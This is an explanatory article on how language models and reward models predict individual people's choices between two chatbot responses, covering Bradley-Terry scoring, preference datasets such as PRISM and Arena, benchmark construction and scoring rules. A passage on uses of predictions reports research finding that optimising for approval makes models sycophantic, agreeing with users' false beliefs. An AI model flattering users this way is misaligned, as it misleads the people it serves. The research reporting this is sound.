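# How well language models predict individual human preferences between responses

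## What does it mean to predict one person's choice between two responses?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer the same request in many ways, and people differ over which answer they prefer. Companies and researchers collect these preferences by asking a person to read two answers and pick one. Predicting an individual preference means forecasting, often with a language model, which answer a particular person will pick. Most such work tries to predict what people in general would pick, which is a slightly different aim. The two are easy to confuse because one person often picks what most people pick.

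Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. One response says in two sentences to blot the stain, then soak the shirt in cold water with some detergent. The other gives six numbered steps, explains why hot water is a bad idea, and covers stains that have already dried. Both are good answers, but Ruth picks the detailed one and Omar picks the short one. A model gets the question and the two responses, and has to predict each person's choice. From the text alone, it has no reason to predict different choices for Ruth and Omar. Adding twenty of Omar's past choices to its prompt, most of them for the shorter response, would give it a reason to predict that he will pick the short one.

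The question, the two responses and the record of Ruth's choice together form a preference pair. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduce a real pair from PRISM, a collection of people's judgements on chatbot replies. A person asked who the president of South Africa was. One model replied with just the name Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The person chose the second reply, but the pair doesn't record why. They may have known that Zuma had left office, liked the caution, or just preferred a full sentence. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, call the problem of working out the reason for a choice preference attribution.

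Two kinds of predictor are common. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to say which response is better, or which one a person will prefer. These questions can have different answers, since Omar can agree that the six-step answer is better and still pick the short one. A reward model gives each response a score, and the response with the higher score is the predicted choice. Engineers often build a reward model by replacing a pretrained language model's final output layer with a layer that produces a single score, then training the result on preference pairs, as Liu and colleagues describe.

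The usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of response pairs for which the predictor picks the response the person chose. Random guessing scores about 50% on pairs without ties. A correct prediction counts the same whether the predictor was confident or nearly undecided.

### From scores to probabilities

The standard link between scores and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of response A and r(B) for the score of response B. The probability that A wins is then

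P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Let A be the detailed answer about the wine stain, with a score of 2.0, and B the short one, with a score of 1.2. The gap is 0.8, so the formula gives the detailed answer a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.449), or about 69%. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Because only the gap matters, scores of 102.0 and 101.2 would also give 69%, and a score has meaning only in comparison with another score. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible under the formula.

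A 69% preference for a detailed answer over a short one can arise in two ways. Either 69 people out of 100 firmly want the detailed answer and 31 firmly want the short one, or all 100 waver and each would pick the detailed answer 69% of the time. If each person votes only once, the data look the same. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, point out that the standard procedure, which uses one set of scores for everybody, treats differences between users as noise around a ranking they all share.

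The personal version adds a subscript u for the person:

P_u(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_u(A) − r_u(B))))

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses the formula in this form. Suppose Ruth's scores are 2.4 for the detailed answer and 0.9 for the short one, while Omar's are 0.7 and 1.9. Ruth then picks the detailed answer with a probability of 82%, and Omar with a probability of 23%. Their separate scores represent the disagreement between them, which a single r could only treat as noise. The remaining uncertainty comes from each person's own inconsistency.

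A shared r can be estimated from everyone's votes, but whatever is peculiar to r_u has to be estimated from what is known about u, which Ryan and colleagues note is often only 5 to 15 pairs. They also define the personal choice deterministically, as whichever response has the higher personal score. This definition doesn't allow for a person answering the same question differently on two days. Real people do this, and it limits how accurate any predictor can be.

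### The average person, the group and the individual

"What the average person prefers" can mean the response with the higher average score or the one that gets more votes, and these can differ. Suppose two people favour response A over response B by a gap of 1.5, and a third favours B by a gap of 4. B's average score is higher by 0.33. But the formula gives A an 82% chance of being chosen by each of its two supporters and a 2% chance with the third person. These average to 55%, so A gets more votes, and a reward model with one score per response ranks A higher. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) reports that when people differ, the fitted scores follow the Borda rule even with unlimited data, ranking options by how often they beat the others. Aiyer and Shao show that guaranteeing recovery of the order by average score requires asking the same person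 about the same pair repeatedly, with more repeats needed the closer the two options are.

The average describes individual people better for some features of a response than for others. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, used about 115,000 votes on Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two anonymous models, to estimate how much tastes vary. For a user with average tastes, a response one standard deviation longer wins 60% of the time against an otherwise identical one. Only an estimated 9% of users prefer the shorter one, which puts Omar in a small minority. Users are divided far more evenly on tables. A response with a table wins 54% of the time for the average user, but an estimated 42% of users prefer a response without one. Because the estimation treats every vote as independent, it can't be used to identify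 which users dislike tables, and some of the apparent variation between users may come from one person wanting different things on different occasions.

In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) argue that a ranking averaged over a software developer who wants concise, technical replies and a creative writer who wants elaborate ones may recommend a model that suits neither. They ranked language models separately for each of 115 active Arena users and compared each personal ranking with the overall one. The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo ratings and 0.04 with Bradley-Terry scores. They interpret the lower figure as a sign that most users' preferences bear little relation to the consensus. This is probably too strong, because the average user contributed 59 distinct queries, spread over some twenty models, and rankings fitted to so few votes would vary widely from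 user to user even if everybody had the same taste.

A prediction can also be about a group, such as women over sixty or engineers in Brazil, which is narrower than the overall average but broader than one person. A predictor can get the split of choices within a group exactly right and still be useless for predicting what each member chooses. Suppose five people in a group of ten choose the short answer and five choose the detailed one. A predictor that assigns each person the opposite choice still predicts a five-five split, but it is wrong about all ten people.

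Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, looked for a milder version of this in survey answers. They gave seven language models the age, education, occupation and similar details of 1,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, and had the models answer 55 survey questions as each respondent would. For five of the seven models, these details raised the correlation between the predicted and real answers. But the predicted answers also bunched together. With the most accurate model, they were closer to the middle of the respondent's demographic group than the respondent's own answers were in 83% of cases. When the researchers used another group member's real answers in place of the predictions, the figure was about 50%. These percentages don't apply to preference pairs, which differ from survey questions about values, but the pattern is a reason to check whether a predictor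 given someone's demographic details is predicting that person's choices or those typical of their group.

### How a predictor can be right without knowing anyone

A non-personal predictor gets the prompt and the two responses but nothing about the person. It can still predict individual choices well, as a made-up example with five people and four prompts shows. Each prompt has one short and one detailed response, and the consensus is the response most of the five chose.

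| Prompt | Ruth | Omar | Ines | Paul | Mei | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine stain | detailed | short | detailed | detailed | detailed | detailed |
| Boiling an egg | short | short | short | short | detailed | short |
| Choosing a laptop | detailed | short | detailed | detailed | short | detailed |
| Explaining inflation | detailed | short | detailed | short | detailed | detailed |
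| Right if the predictor names the consensus | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 14 of 20 |

A predictor that always picks the consensus choice gets 14 of the 20 choices right, a pairwise accuracy of 70%. It only needs to know that people usually want detail but seldom want it about eggs. No non-personal predictor could score higher here, because it has to give everyone in a row the same answer, and no answer is right for more people than the majority's. When Ruth and Omar choose differently on the same pair, the prediction must be wrong for one of them, however capable the model is.

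The other six choices are deviation items, pairs on which a person's choice differs from the consensus. The consensus predictor gets all six wrong. Its overall accuracy is 70%, but the deviations cluster on particular people, so it is 100% accurate for Ruth and 25% for Omar. A personalised predictor also uses information about the person. If it learned just that Omar chooses the short answer, it would get 17 of the 20 choices right.

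People often disagree with the majority about which response is better. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 trained annotators compared pairs of chatbot responses and could choose either response or "neutral". They departed from the consensus on 20.2% of items when judging harmlessness and 23.3% when judging helpfulness. A predictor that always chose the consensus label would have been wrong about those judgements. The consensus was the majority label among the three people who judged the item, including the annotator in question, so annotators would probably have agreed less often with a majority drawn only from other people.

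### One reply or a whole conversation

Per-reply prediction means predicting a choice between two replies to the same message in the same context. Ruth and Omar's wine stain is an example, since everything before the two replies is identical.

Conversation-level prediction means predicting which of two whole conversations a person prefers, or which of the models behind them. The conversations may share only their starting point, because each reply changes what the person writes next.

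A person can prefer one reply when comparing two, yet prefer the conversation that the other reply leads to. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that lacks the information to answer well. Side by side, a direct answer usually looks better than a question back to the user. But if the question leads to a much better answer two messages later, the person may prefer the conversation that contained it, which nobody could have known from comparing the two replies alone.

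*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) tests models at both scales on 200 emotional conversations between people and chatbots. At every turn, the model predicts the participant's ranking of three versions of the reply: the original, a second attempt that the chatbot wrote after the participant had stated their preferences, and one that the participant drafted. At the end, the model predicts how the participant rated the whole conversation. This last task is related to conversation-level prediction but not quite the same, because it concerns a rating of a single conversation.

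### What the predictions are for

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so developers use LLM judges instead of people to evaluate models. They also use predicted preferences in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model scores the language model's responses. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely, while a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

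A predictor can also choose which response to return when a user sends a prompt. The simplest method, best-of-N, generates N candidates and returns the one with the highest score. Fradkin and colleagues simulated a personalized version, in which a service picks among ten models' replies to each prompt. Picking by average tastes beat the best single model 54% of the time, and picking by the particular user's tastes beat it 65% of the time. The users were also simulated, and the simulation gave the service their exact tastes, so the 65% figure shows how well personalized selection works with perfect knowledge of a user's tastes.

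All of these uses favour the response likely to win approval, and people sometimes approve of being told they are right when they are wrong. A model that is good at predicting approval, or one trained on such predictions, may therefore learn to flatter, which is known as sycophancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that optimising a learned score increases agreement with users' false beliefs if agreeing responses are over-represented among the high-scoring ones.

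*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared chosen and rejected responses in three large datasets. The chosen response was more often the more agreeable one, but only by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the preference was often clearest where agreement was appropriate. Personal information had a clearer effect. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Those models were writing replies, not predicting choices, so this is only indirect evidence about personalised predictors. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links stored user profiles to more agreement, though not in GPT 5.1. It argues that a model can personalise its advice without mirroring the user, by taking account of how someone sees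 themselves while still offering constructive guidance.

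## Which datasets record what individual people chose?

Many published preference datasets don't record who made each choice, so they don't help with predicting individual preferences. Anthropic's HH dataset, for example, has 169,352 comparisons by 115 annotators, but Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that the published data don't show which annotator made each one.

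A dataset for testing predictions of individual preferences needs a lasting identifier for each person, so that researchers can find all of that person's choices. It needs several choices per person, some as evidence of the person's taste and others to test the predictions. It also needs pairs on which people could reasonably differ. When one response answers the question and the other is gibberish, nearly everyone picks the same one, so a model can predict a person's choice without knowing anything about that person.

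Datasets are much more useful for testing these predictions when several people judge the same pair of responses, but few have this overlap. Without it, there is no consensus to compare a person's choice with, and a wrong prediction could mean either that the person has unusual taste or that the predictor is bad at judging responses.

Researchers often use Arena votes and PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Other datasets include Community Alignment, from Zhang and colleagues, and *CoVal*, from Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI. Ryan and colleagues filtered PRISM and Arena to make a test called PersonalRewardBench. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) made a separate test with a similar name, *Personalized RewardBench*. Its labels, like those of *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025), don't come from people's choices.

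| Dataset | People | Judgements per person | Who wrote the prompts | Form of the label | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,396 | median 19 | participants | rating of each response, 1–100 | multiple |
| Arena, early release | 13,383 | mean 2.5 | visitors | A, B, tie or both bad | single and multiple |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | median 67 | researchers and annotators | best of four | 2–4 |
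| CoVal | about 1,000 | up to 20 | researchers (synthetic) | ranking of four | single |
| PersonalRewardBench, Arena part | 131 | median 7 pairs | visitors | A or B | mostly single |
| PersonalRewardBench, PRISM part | 720 or 723 | median 22 pairs | participants | pair derived from ratings | mostly multiple |
| Personalized RewardBench | 2,830 | 1 pair | users in an existing question dataset | the response written to fit the user's rubric | single |
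| PersonalLLM | none (simulated) | any number | existing prompt collections | higher score from a mix of reward models | single |

A judgement provides more evidence in some rows than in others. An Arena vote for A or B gives one pairwise comparison. Picking the best of four responses gives three, and ranking all four gives six.

### PRISM

Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people in late 2023 through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38, but all spoke English, and the sample leaned towards white, Western and educated people. They first filled in a survey about themselves, their values and how they wanted a chatbot to behave. Of the 1,500, 1,396 went on to talk to chatbots. The researchers asked each of them for six conversations: two about anything, two about something connected with their values, and two about something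 controversial in their community or country. An ID links every rating to the participant's survey answers, so researchers can use PRISM to test predictors based on demographic details as well as those based on past choices.

Participants wrote all their own messages. Up to four models replied to the opening message, and the participant rated each reply by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show it. The rest of the conversation used only the model with the highest score, which gave two replies to each later message, sampled with some randomness.

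Opening-turn and later-turn pairs are therefore rather different tests. Kirk and colleagues found that two replies from the same model are more alike in style and content than replies from different models, and that participants score them more similarly, so chance probably decides more of the later choices. Omar's taste for short answers would be hard to detect on any turn, because the researchers told every model to keep to 50 words.

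Researchers convert ratings into pairs in different ways. Suppose Ruth gives four opening replies 82, 74, 55 and 51. Ryan and colleagues form all six possible pairs and drop those that differ by less than 10%. That removes 82 against 74 and 55 against 51, leaving four pairs. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), which proposes a personalised reward model, uses only the pair with the highest and lowest scores, 82 against 51. Pairs with the widest gap are presumably easier to predict, so two accuracies reported on PRISM may not be comparable.

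Both methods treat ratings as choices, although Ruth never had to choose between the reply she rated 74 and the one she rated 55. The pairs from one turn also aren't independent evidence, because ratings on a single scale always give a consistent order. If the reply rated 82 is preferred to the one rated 74, and that one is preferred to the one rated 55, then the first must be preferred to the third. Someone who compared each pair separately could contradict themselves by choosing the third over the first.

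PRISM also has only one annotator per prompt, so it can't show whether someone disagreed with the consensus. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) uses PRISM to test a method for tracking changes in taste, and says that the same response can score 85 from one user and 40 from another. PRISM can hardly show this, because even if two participants both asked about abortion, each worded the question differently and rated the replies to their own version.

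### Arena votes

Arena visitors write their own prompts and may continue the conversation before they vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. Only the first two show which response the visitor preferred. A vote after several messages may reflect everything the two models have written, not only their latest replies.

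The main advantage of these votes is that people judge answers to their own questions without knowing which company's model wrote them. But Fradkin and colleagues note that the data come only from people who chose to use Arena and chose to vote. Many visitors also come to test the models. Ryan and colleagues report that the most popular subjects are software errors and questions about AI and software, where one answer is often just wrong.

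Sources describe different Arena releases, and only some describe votes as linked to individual people. The early release that Ryan and colleagues used has 33,000 conversations from 13,383 identified users. *PerSPL* (2026), which proposes a way to learn preferences from few labelled pairs, also groups Arena votes by user. It keeps only active users, as Gârbacea and colleagues did, and gives its method 25 labelled pairs from each person in the training set and 12 from each new person. Fradkin and colleagues combined two later releases, covering June to August 2024 and April to July 2025. They list the prompt, the responses, the models' names and the vote in each record but don't mention a user ID, so it's unclear whether the files contain one.

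An ID from a free public website is also weaker evidence than a paid participant's account that one person made all the choices recorded under it. If two colleagues shared an ID, a personalised predictor would be trained on a mixture of their preferences.

### When the responses are too alike

A dataset can record many choices per person and still reveal little about their preferences if the responses offered don't differ in ways that person cares about. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone telling a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. One person would like an answer that draws on their faith, while another would prefer a secular one. If all the candidate answers are secular, the religious person still picks one, but the choice doesn't show that they wanted a religious answer.

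Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and picked one of four responses to each. The researchers chose three of the four to represent the two ends and the middle of a difference in values, such as traditional versus secular, or security versus self-expression. In all five countries, people's choices varied widely along both dimensions. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers were secular and self-expressive. By the researchers' measure, those answers matched the preferences of 41% of people.

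Preference datasets usually contain independently sampled candidate responses, as PRISM does. When Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four responses this way, 15% of the sets, averaged across models, included at least one traditional response, and 30% included at least one that emphasised security. Asking a model to write four responses together "that represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely.

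They then used PRISM's opening prompts to test whether the difference affects learning. They fine-tuned Llama models to favour a particular value, using either independently sampled candidate responses (including PRISM's own, from 21 models) or negatively correlated ones. With independent candidates, the tuned models expressed the intended value better than the original models only about half the time, roughly chance level. With negatively correlated candidates, they did so about 70% to 90% of the time.

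In this experiment GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, both picked the "preferred" response and judged the results. This isolates the effect of the candidate responses, but the experiment used no human choices. It is good evidence that PRISM is a poor dataset for learning whether someone wants traditional answers, but much weaker evidence about tone or directness, because PRISM's responses may differ enough in those respects to reveal a preference.

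Zhang and colleagues built the Community Alignment dataset in response. Paid annotators in the same five countries picked the best of four responses on each of two to four turns per conversation. The researchers supplied some of the opening prompts, and the annotators wrote the rest and all the later messages. On the opening turn, three of the responses came from negatively correlated sampling and the fourth was an ordinary Llama response. The median annotator made 67 choices over 26 conversations, compared with 19 choices over 6 conversations in PRISM. 44% of the choices also come with a written reason, which helps with preference attribution.

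At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can work out a consensus and find deviation items among real choices. But the responses differ more from each other than those a user would ordinarily get. Knowing that Omar is religious could help a lot in predicting his choice between responses designed to bring out such differences, but very little with two ordinary replies about a wine stain.

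CoVal has a similar design. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of up to 20 prompts, many on contested subjects such as universal basic income. Hitzig and colleagues had a model list different views of the ideal answer and then write responses to match. Someone who completed all 20 rankings supplied 120 pairs, more than most people in the other datasets, but didn't write any of the prompts.

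Some other sources cover narrower subjects. TL;DR, which contains comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, is organised by annotator, and *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization* uses 100 or 150 choices from each person in its training set. But people's preferences between summaries may not predict their preferences between pieces of advice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collected 821 usable judgements from 87 people, about nine each, on how chatbots should use what they remember about a user.

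### How PersonalRewardBench selects its pairs

To build a test from choices that personal information could help predict, Ryan and colleagues applied three filters to the early Arena release and PRISM. The table gives their count of the pairs left at each stage, with the number of users in brackets.

| Stage | Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 33,000 (13,383) | 68,371 (1,396) |
| Users with at least five pairs | 10,092 (1,004) | 52,580 (1,294) |
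| Questions open to personal taste | 3,927 (353) | 26,663 (734) |
| Pairs on which LLM judges disagree | 1,338 (131) | 16,705 (720) |

The 68,371 in the PRISM column is the number of rated responses that Kirk and colleagues report. PRISM can't contain that many pairs, because its 8,011 opening turns give at most six pairs each and its 19,161 later turns give one each, for a maximum of 67,227. Ryan and colleagues also put the final number of PRISM users at 720 in some places and 723 in others. Both discrepancies are too small to matter much.

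The minimum of five pairs per user excludes more than 90% of Arena users. Those who remain voted more than most, and their tastes may also be unusual.

For the taste filter, GPT-4o-mini classified pairs by whether reasonable people could disagree about which response was better. The filter kept requests such as explaining gravity to a five-year-old and removed requests to sort a list of numbers. Its labels matched the researchers' hand labels 83% of the time, so it probably misclassified a fair number of pairs.

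The last filter used five LLM judges: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, two Llama models and a Qwen model. Each judged every pair twice, once with the responses in each order. Ryan and colleagues removed the pairs on which all five agreed. They reasoned that the person's choice in such a pair was either too obvious to be interesting or, if it differed from the judges' choice, likely to be a mistake or deliberately perverse.

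This pushes the scores of LLM judges towards 50%. Suppose the five judges agree on 60 of 100 pairs, and people chose the response the judges favoured on 48 of those 60. On the other 40 pairs, where the judges split, a typical judge gets 22 right. Its accuracy is 70% on all 100 pairs but 55% on the 40 that the filter keeps, because the filter removed the easier pairs. If each judge gave a single verdict per pair, then on every remaining pair at least one of the five would be wrong, so their average accuracy couldn't exceed 80% whatever people chose.

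This lowers scores most for the judges used in the filter and for models similar to them. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the five judges, gets 57% on the Arena part without personal information, but that shouldn't be read as its accuracy on ordinary Arena votes. A newer model could score higher partly because it errs on different pairs.

The filter also removes the 12 pairs on which the person disagreed with all five judges. Some of these will be careless clicks. Others will be like Omar's choice of a short answer that every judge thought was worse, which a non-personal predictor would miss but a personalised one might get right. One question from the discarded conversations asked for films like the video game *Factorio*, which is clearly a matter of taste. Removing such pairs may hide some of the benefit of personal information. Judges can also split on a pair because they find the question difficult,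 so their disagreement doesn't guarantee that people would disagree.

After filtering, Ryan and colleagues put half the users in the test set. They sorted each user's conversations by date, used the first 70% as past choices and held back the last 30% for prediction. A typical Arena user, with seven pairs, therefore has about five past choices and two to predict. The test set's 89 Arena users provide roughly 270 choices to predict, too few to detect small differences between predictors.

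The PRISM part is much larger but more repetitive. The median user's 22 pairs come from just five conversations, so past choices often concern the same few subjects. The 16,705 pairs involve 10,935 distinct messages in 3,897 conversations, so at least 7,000 pairs must come from later turns, where the same model wrote both replies.

### Labels that don't come from choices

Personalized RewardBench avoids the shortage of data by generating its response pairs. The questions come from LaMP-QA, a dataset that gives each question a personal rubric listing the points an answer should cover to satisfy the person who asked. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response to meet the rubric and another to avoid it. The benchmark counts the response that meets the rubric as the chosen one, although the person who asked never saw either.

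Ma and colleagues say that the two responses are equally good in general and differ only in how well they fit the person. They had five annotators rate the responses from 1 to 5, so readers can check this claim against the average ratings. In each cell, the chosen response's average comes first.

| Rating | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 4.94 / 4.55 | 4.96 / 4.66 | 4.99 / 4.72 |
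| Relevance | 4.99 / 4.53 | 4.97 / 4.63 | 4.98 / 4.50 |
| Helpfulness | 4.89 / 4.39 | 4.95 / 4.55 | 4.97 / 4.30 |
| Fit with the rubric | 4.84 / 1.46 | 4.88 / 1.44 | 4.93 / 1.49 |

On average, the chosen response scores 0.27 to 0.67 points higher on each of the nine measures of general quality. Each average covers at least 767 pairs, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences. The gap in rubric fit is far larger, at about 3.4 points, so personal fit is still the main difference, but a predictor that simply prefers better answers can use the differences in general quality. Annotators may have marked a response down for helpfulness because it missed what this particular person needed, in which case the ratings wouldn't let us separate general quality from personal fit.

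Reward models with no information about the user score well above 50% here. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between personal rubrics and what most people want, such as clear structure and practical advice. They also tested whether style gave away the chosen response. Simple classifiers that used only the frequencies of 150 common function words identified it 61% to 65% of the time. Ma and colleagues consider this too low for a reliable shortcut, and paraphrasing all the responses changed reward models' average accuracy by about two points at most. This suggests that the reward models rely little on style, but the classifiers' results still show that the wording carries some trace of the instructions Gemini was following.

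When Gemini 3 Flash sees the rubric, it identifies the chosen response about 98% to 99% of the time. This confirms that the responses follow their instructions, but it is weak evidence of what people would pick. A real person might well choose a response that skips two points on the rubric if it is shorter or kinder. The benchmark also has a chosen response for only one question per user, so it can't test learning from past choices. It provides the user's earlier questions as evidence instead.

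Ma and colleagues argue that their benchmark is nonetheless better than PersonalRewardBench at identifying reward models useful in practice. They ranked six reward models by accuracy on each benchmark, and again by how well the responses each model selected from 16 candidates satisfied the rubrics. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.26 for their benchmark and 0.09 for each part of PersonalRewardBench. With only six models, correlations this small are indistinguishable from zero. The comparison also favours their benchmark because it defines usefulness as satisfying the same rubrics that produced the benchmark's labels.

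PersonalLLM dispenses with real people altogether. Zollo and colleagues collected 10,402 prompts, each with responses from eight strong models of the time, and had ten existing reward models score every response. A simulated user is a set of ten weights, and the user's score for a response is the weighted sum of the ten scores:

R_u(response) = w₁ × RM₁(response) + … + w₁₀ × RM₁₀(response)

An example with two reward models shows how this creates disagreement. Suppose the first gives response A a score of 3 and response B a score of 1, while the second gives A 0 and B 2. A user who weights the models 0.8 and 0.2 scores A at 2.4 and B at 1.2, and picks A. A user with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 scores them at 0.9 and 1.7, and picks B. Zollo and colleagues draw the weights at random, with a setting that controls how uneven they are. The results range from users who each almost copy a single reward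 model to users who all weight the ten models similarly and choose alike.

In PersonalLLM's simulated populations of 1,000 users, the most popular of the eight responses won a majority on only about half the prompts. When Zollo and colleagues instead prompted one reward model to play 1,000 different personas, the most popular response won a majority on close to 90% of prompts. PersonalLLM's users therefore do disagree, but not necessarily about the same things as people do. Zollo and colleagues present the simulation as a testbed for developing methods when human judgements are too expensive to collect repeatedly, and they don't claim that it closely resembles human behaviour.

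PersonalLLM has advantages for that purpose, since researchers can create as many simulated users as they like, each with any number of choices. But these users always choose the same way between the same responses, so the highest possible accuracy is 100%. Ten numbers also describe each user completely. A method that represents people as mixtures of a few shared tastes matches this design, so it could do well on PersonalLLM even if it doesn't describe real people accurately.

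Researchers were still relying on simulated users in September 2026. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) tests personalised reward models on PersonalLLM and on two versions of UF-P, which has even simpler users. In one version, each user prefers either helpfulness or honesty. The other adds users who prefer instruction following and users who prefer truthfulness. These preferences come from existing ratings of the four qualities, so a model only has to work out which quality each user cares about.

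## How is a prediction scored, and what must it beat?

PersonalRewardBench follows the usual steps of an evaluation. Ryan and colleagues put 40% of the users into a training group, 10% into a validation group and the other half into a test group. Later filtering removed people unevenly, so the test group has more than half of the remaining Arena users. They used the training group to develop their methods and the validation group to choose between settings. They left the test group's held-out choices until the end, because the best score from trying twenty settings on those choices would partly reflect luck.

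Each person's past choices are also split in two. If Omar has judged twenty pairs and the last six are the test, the predictor gets the first ten as evidence, and the next four are used to check ideas about him. SynthesizeMe, Ryan and colleagues' method, has a language model suggest reasons for the first ten choices and keeps the reasons that help it predict the next four. Splitting by date mimics real use, where a service has only Omar's earlier choices. A random split could also put one message's replies in the evidence and the next message's replies in the test.

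The predictor then gets each of the six pairs, with the two responses in random order. Some LLM judges favour whichever response comes first. If a data file always listed the chosen response first, such a judge could score nearly 100% whatever the responses said. Ma and colleagues shuffle the responses for this reason. Another option is to ask about every pair in both orders, which also shows how often the order changes the verdict. Order can't affect a reward model, but a reward model can give both responses the same score, which Ma and colleagues count as a wrong prediction.

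If the predictor's pick matches Omar's on four of the six pairs, its accuracy for him is 67%.

### What can leak from training into the test

If a model trains on people's earlier choices, a good score on their later ones shows that it can predict the choices of people in its training data. That may be enough for a service with regular users, but it is weak evidence that the model can predict what new users will prefer.

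Overlap between training and test prompts causes a different problem. Suppose the training data contain Ruth's, Ines's and Mei's choices on the wine stain pair, and the test contains Paul's. The model can memorise that people usually choose the detailed answer in this pair, and then predict Paul's choice correctly without learning anything about Paul or about what makes an answer good.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) describes each person's preferences as a mixture of shared scoring functions, and uses four data sets to separate these problems. The method learns the shared functions from the training set. The validation set has the same people but new prompts. The calibration set has new people and the training prompts, and the method uses it to estimate each new person's mixture. The test set contains only people and prompts that were not used to learn the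 shared functions.

*Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it matters whether users were in the training data, but in a different task. The model assigned news articles to one of 15 categories, using six earlier articles from the same user. For users in the training data, accuracy was 3.2 points higher with their own history than with a similar user's. For new users the advantage was 0.65 points, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 2.2, so there may have been none.

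No way of splitting the data helps if a model has already seen the test data. The early Arena release is public, and Ryan and colleagues think it plausible that Google tuned its Gemini 2.5 models on it.

### Scoring rules that change the result

A predictor's accuracy depends on how researchers treat ties. Suppose Ruth judges 100 pairs of responses, picks a response in 70 of them and calls the other 30 ties. A predictor that always picks a response matches her on 49 of the 70. Its accuracy is 70% if the researchers drop the ties, but 49% if they keep "tie" as a third answer. Random guessing scores 50% without ties and 33% with them, so a score of 49% beats guessing only if ties are included.

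He et al. kept "neutral" as a third answer. Their annotators chose it in 44% of harmlessness judgements and 31% of helpfulness judgements. The four language models they tested, given no examples, chose it between 0.1% and 4% of the time. A judge that never answers "neutral" can't score above 56% on harmlessness, however well it predicts the other judgements. Dropping ties removes this penalty but leaves only the pairs on which the person had a preference, which are presumably easier.

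The score also depends on whether accuracy is averaged over pairs or over people. Suppose a test has 90 of Ruth's pairs and 10 of Omar's, and the predictor gets 72 of hers and 4 of his right. Its accuracy over all pairs is 76%, which mostly describes Ruth because she supplied most of the pairs. The average of Ruth's 80% and Omar's 40% is 60%. Averaging over people counts everyone equally, but it is noisier when some people have only two held-out pairs and can score only 0%, 50% or 100%.

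Unlike accuracy, log loss depends on the predictor's confidence. For each pair, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the response the person chose, so lower is better. The table shows the average log loss of two predictors that each get 7 out of 10 pairs right, and of a third that always gives each response a probability of 0.5.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Log loss |
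|---|---|---|
| 70% confident in every pick | 70% | 0.61 |
| 99% confident in every pick | 70% | 1.39 |
| 50% for both responses on every pair | 50% (picks at random) | 0.69 |

The overconfident predictor scores worse than one that always answers 50%, because it receives a penalty of 4.6 for each of its three mistakes. The 70% predictor is well calibrated, meaning that people choose the responses it rates at 70% about 70% of the time. Calibration alone doesn't make a predictor useful. If the order of the responses is shuffled, always answering 50% is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which response a person will prefer.

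Reward models supply probabilities through the Bradley-Terry formula, while LLM judges usually just pick a response. If a judge answers without first writing out its reasoning, researchers can use the probability it assigned to each possible answer. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this because it removes the randomness of sampling one answer.

### What a predictor must beat

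A pairwise accuracy of 62% means little until there is something to compare it with.

| Baseline | What beating it shows |
|---|---|
| Guessing | The predictor has picked up something relevant to the choice |
| The person's most frequent label | It can tell one pair from another, and doesn't just know that this person often answers "neutral" |
| A non-personal predictor | The added information helps, though not necessarily because it is about this person |
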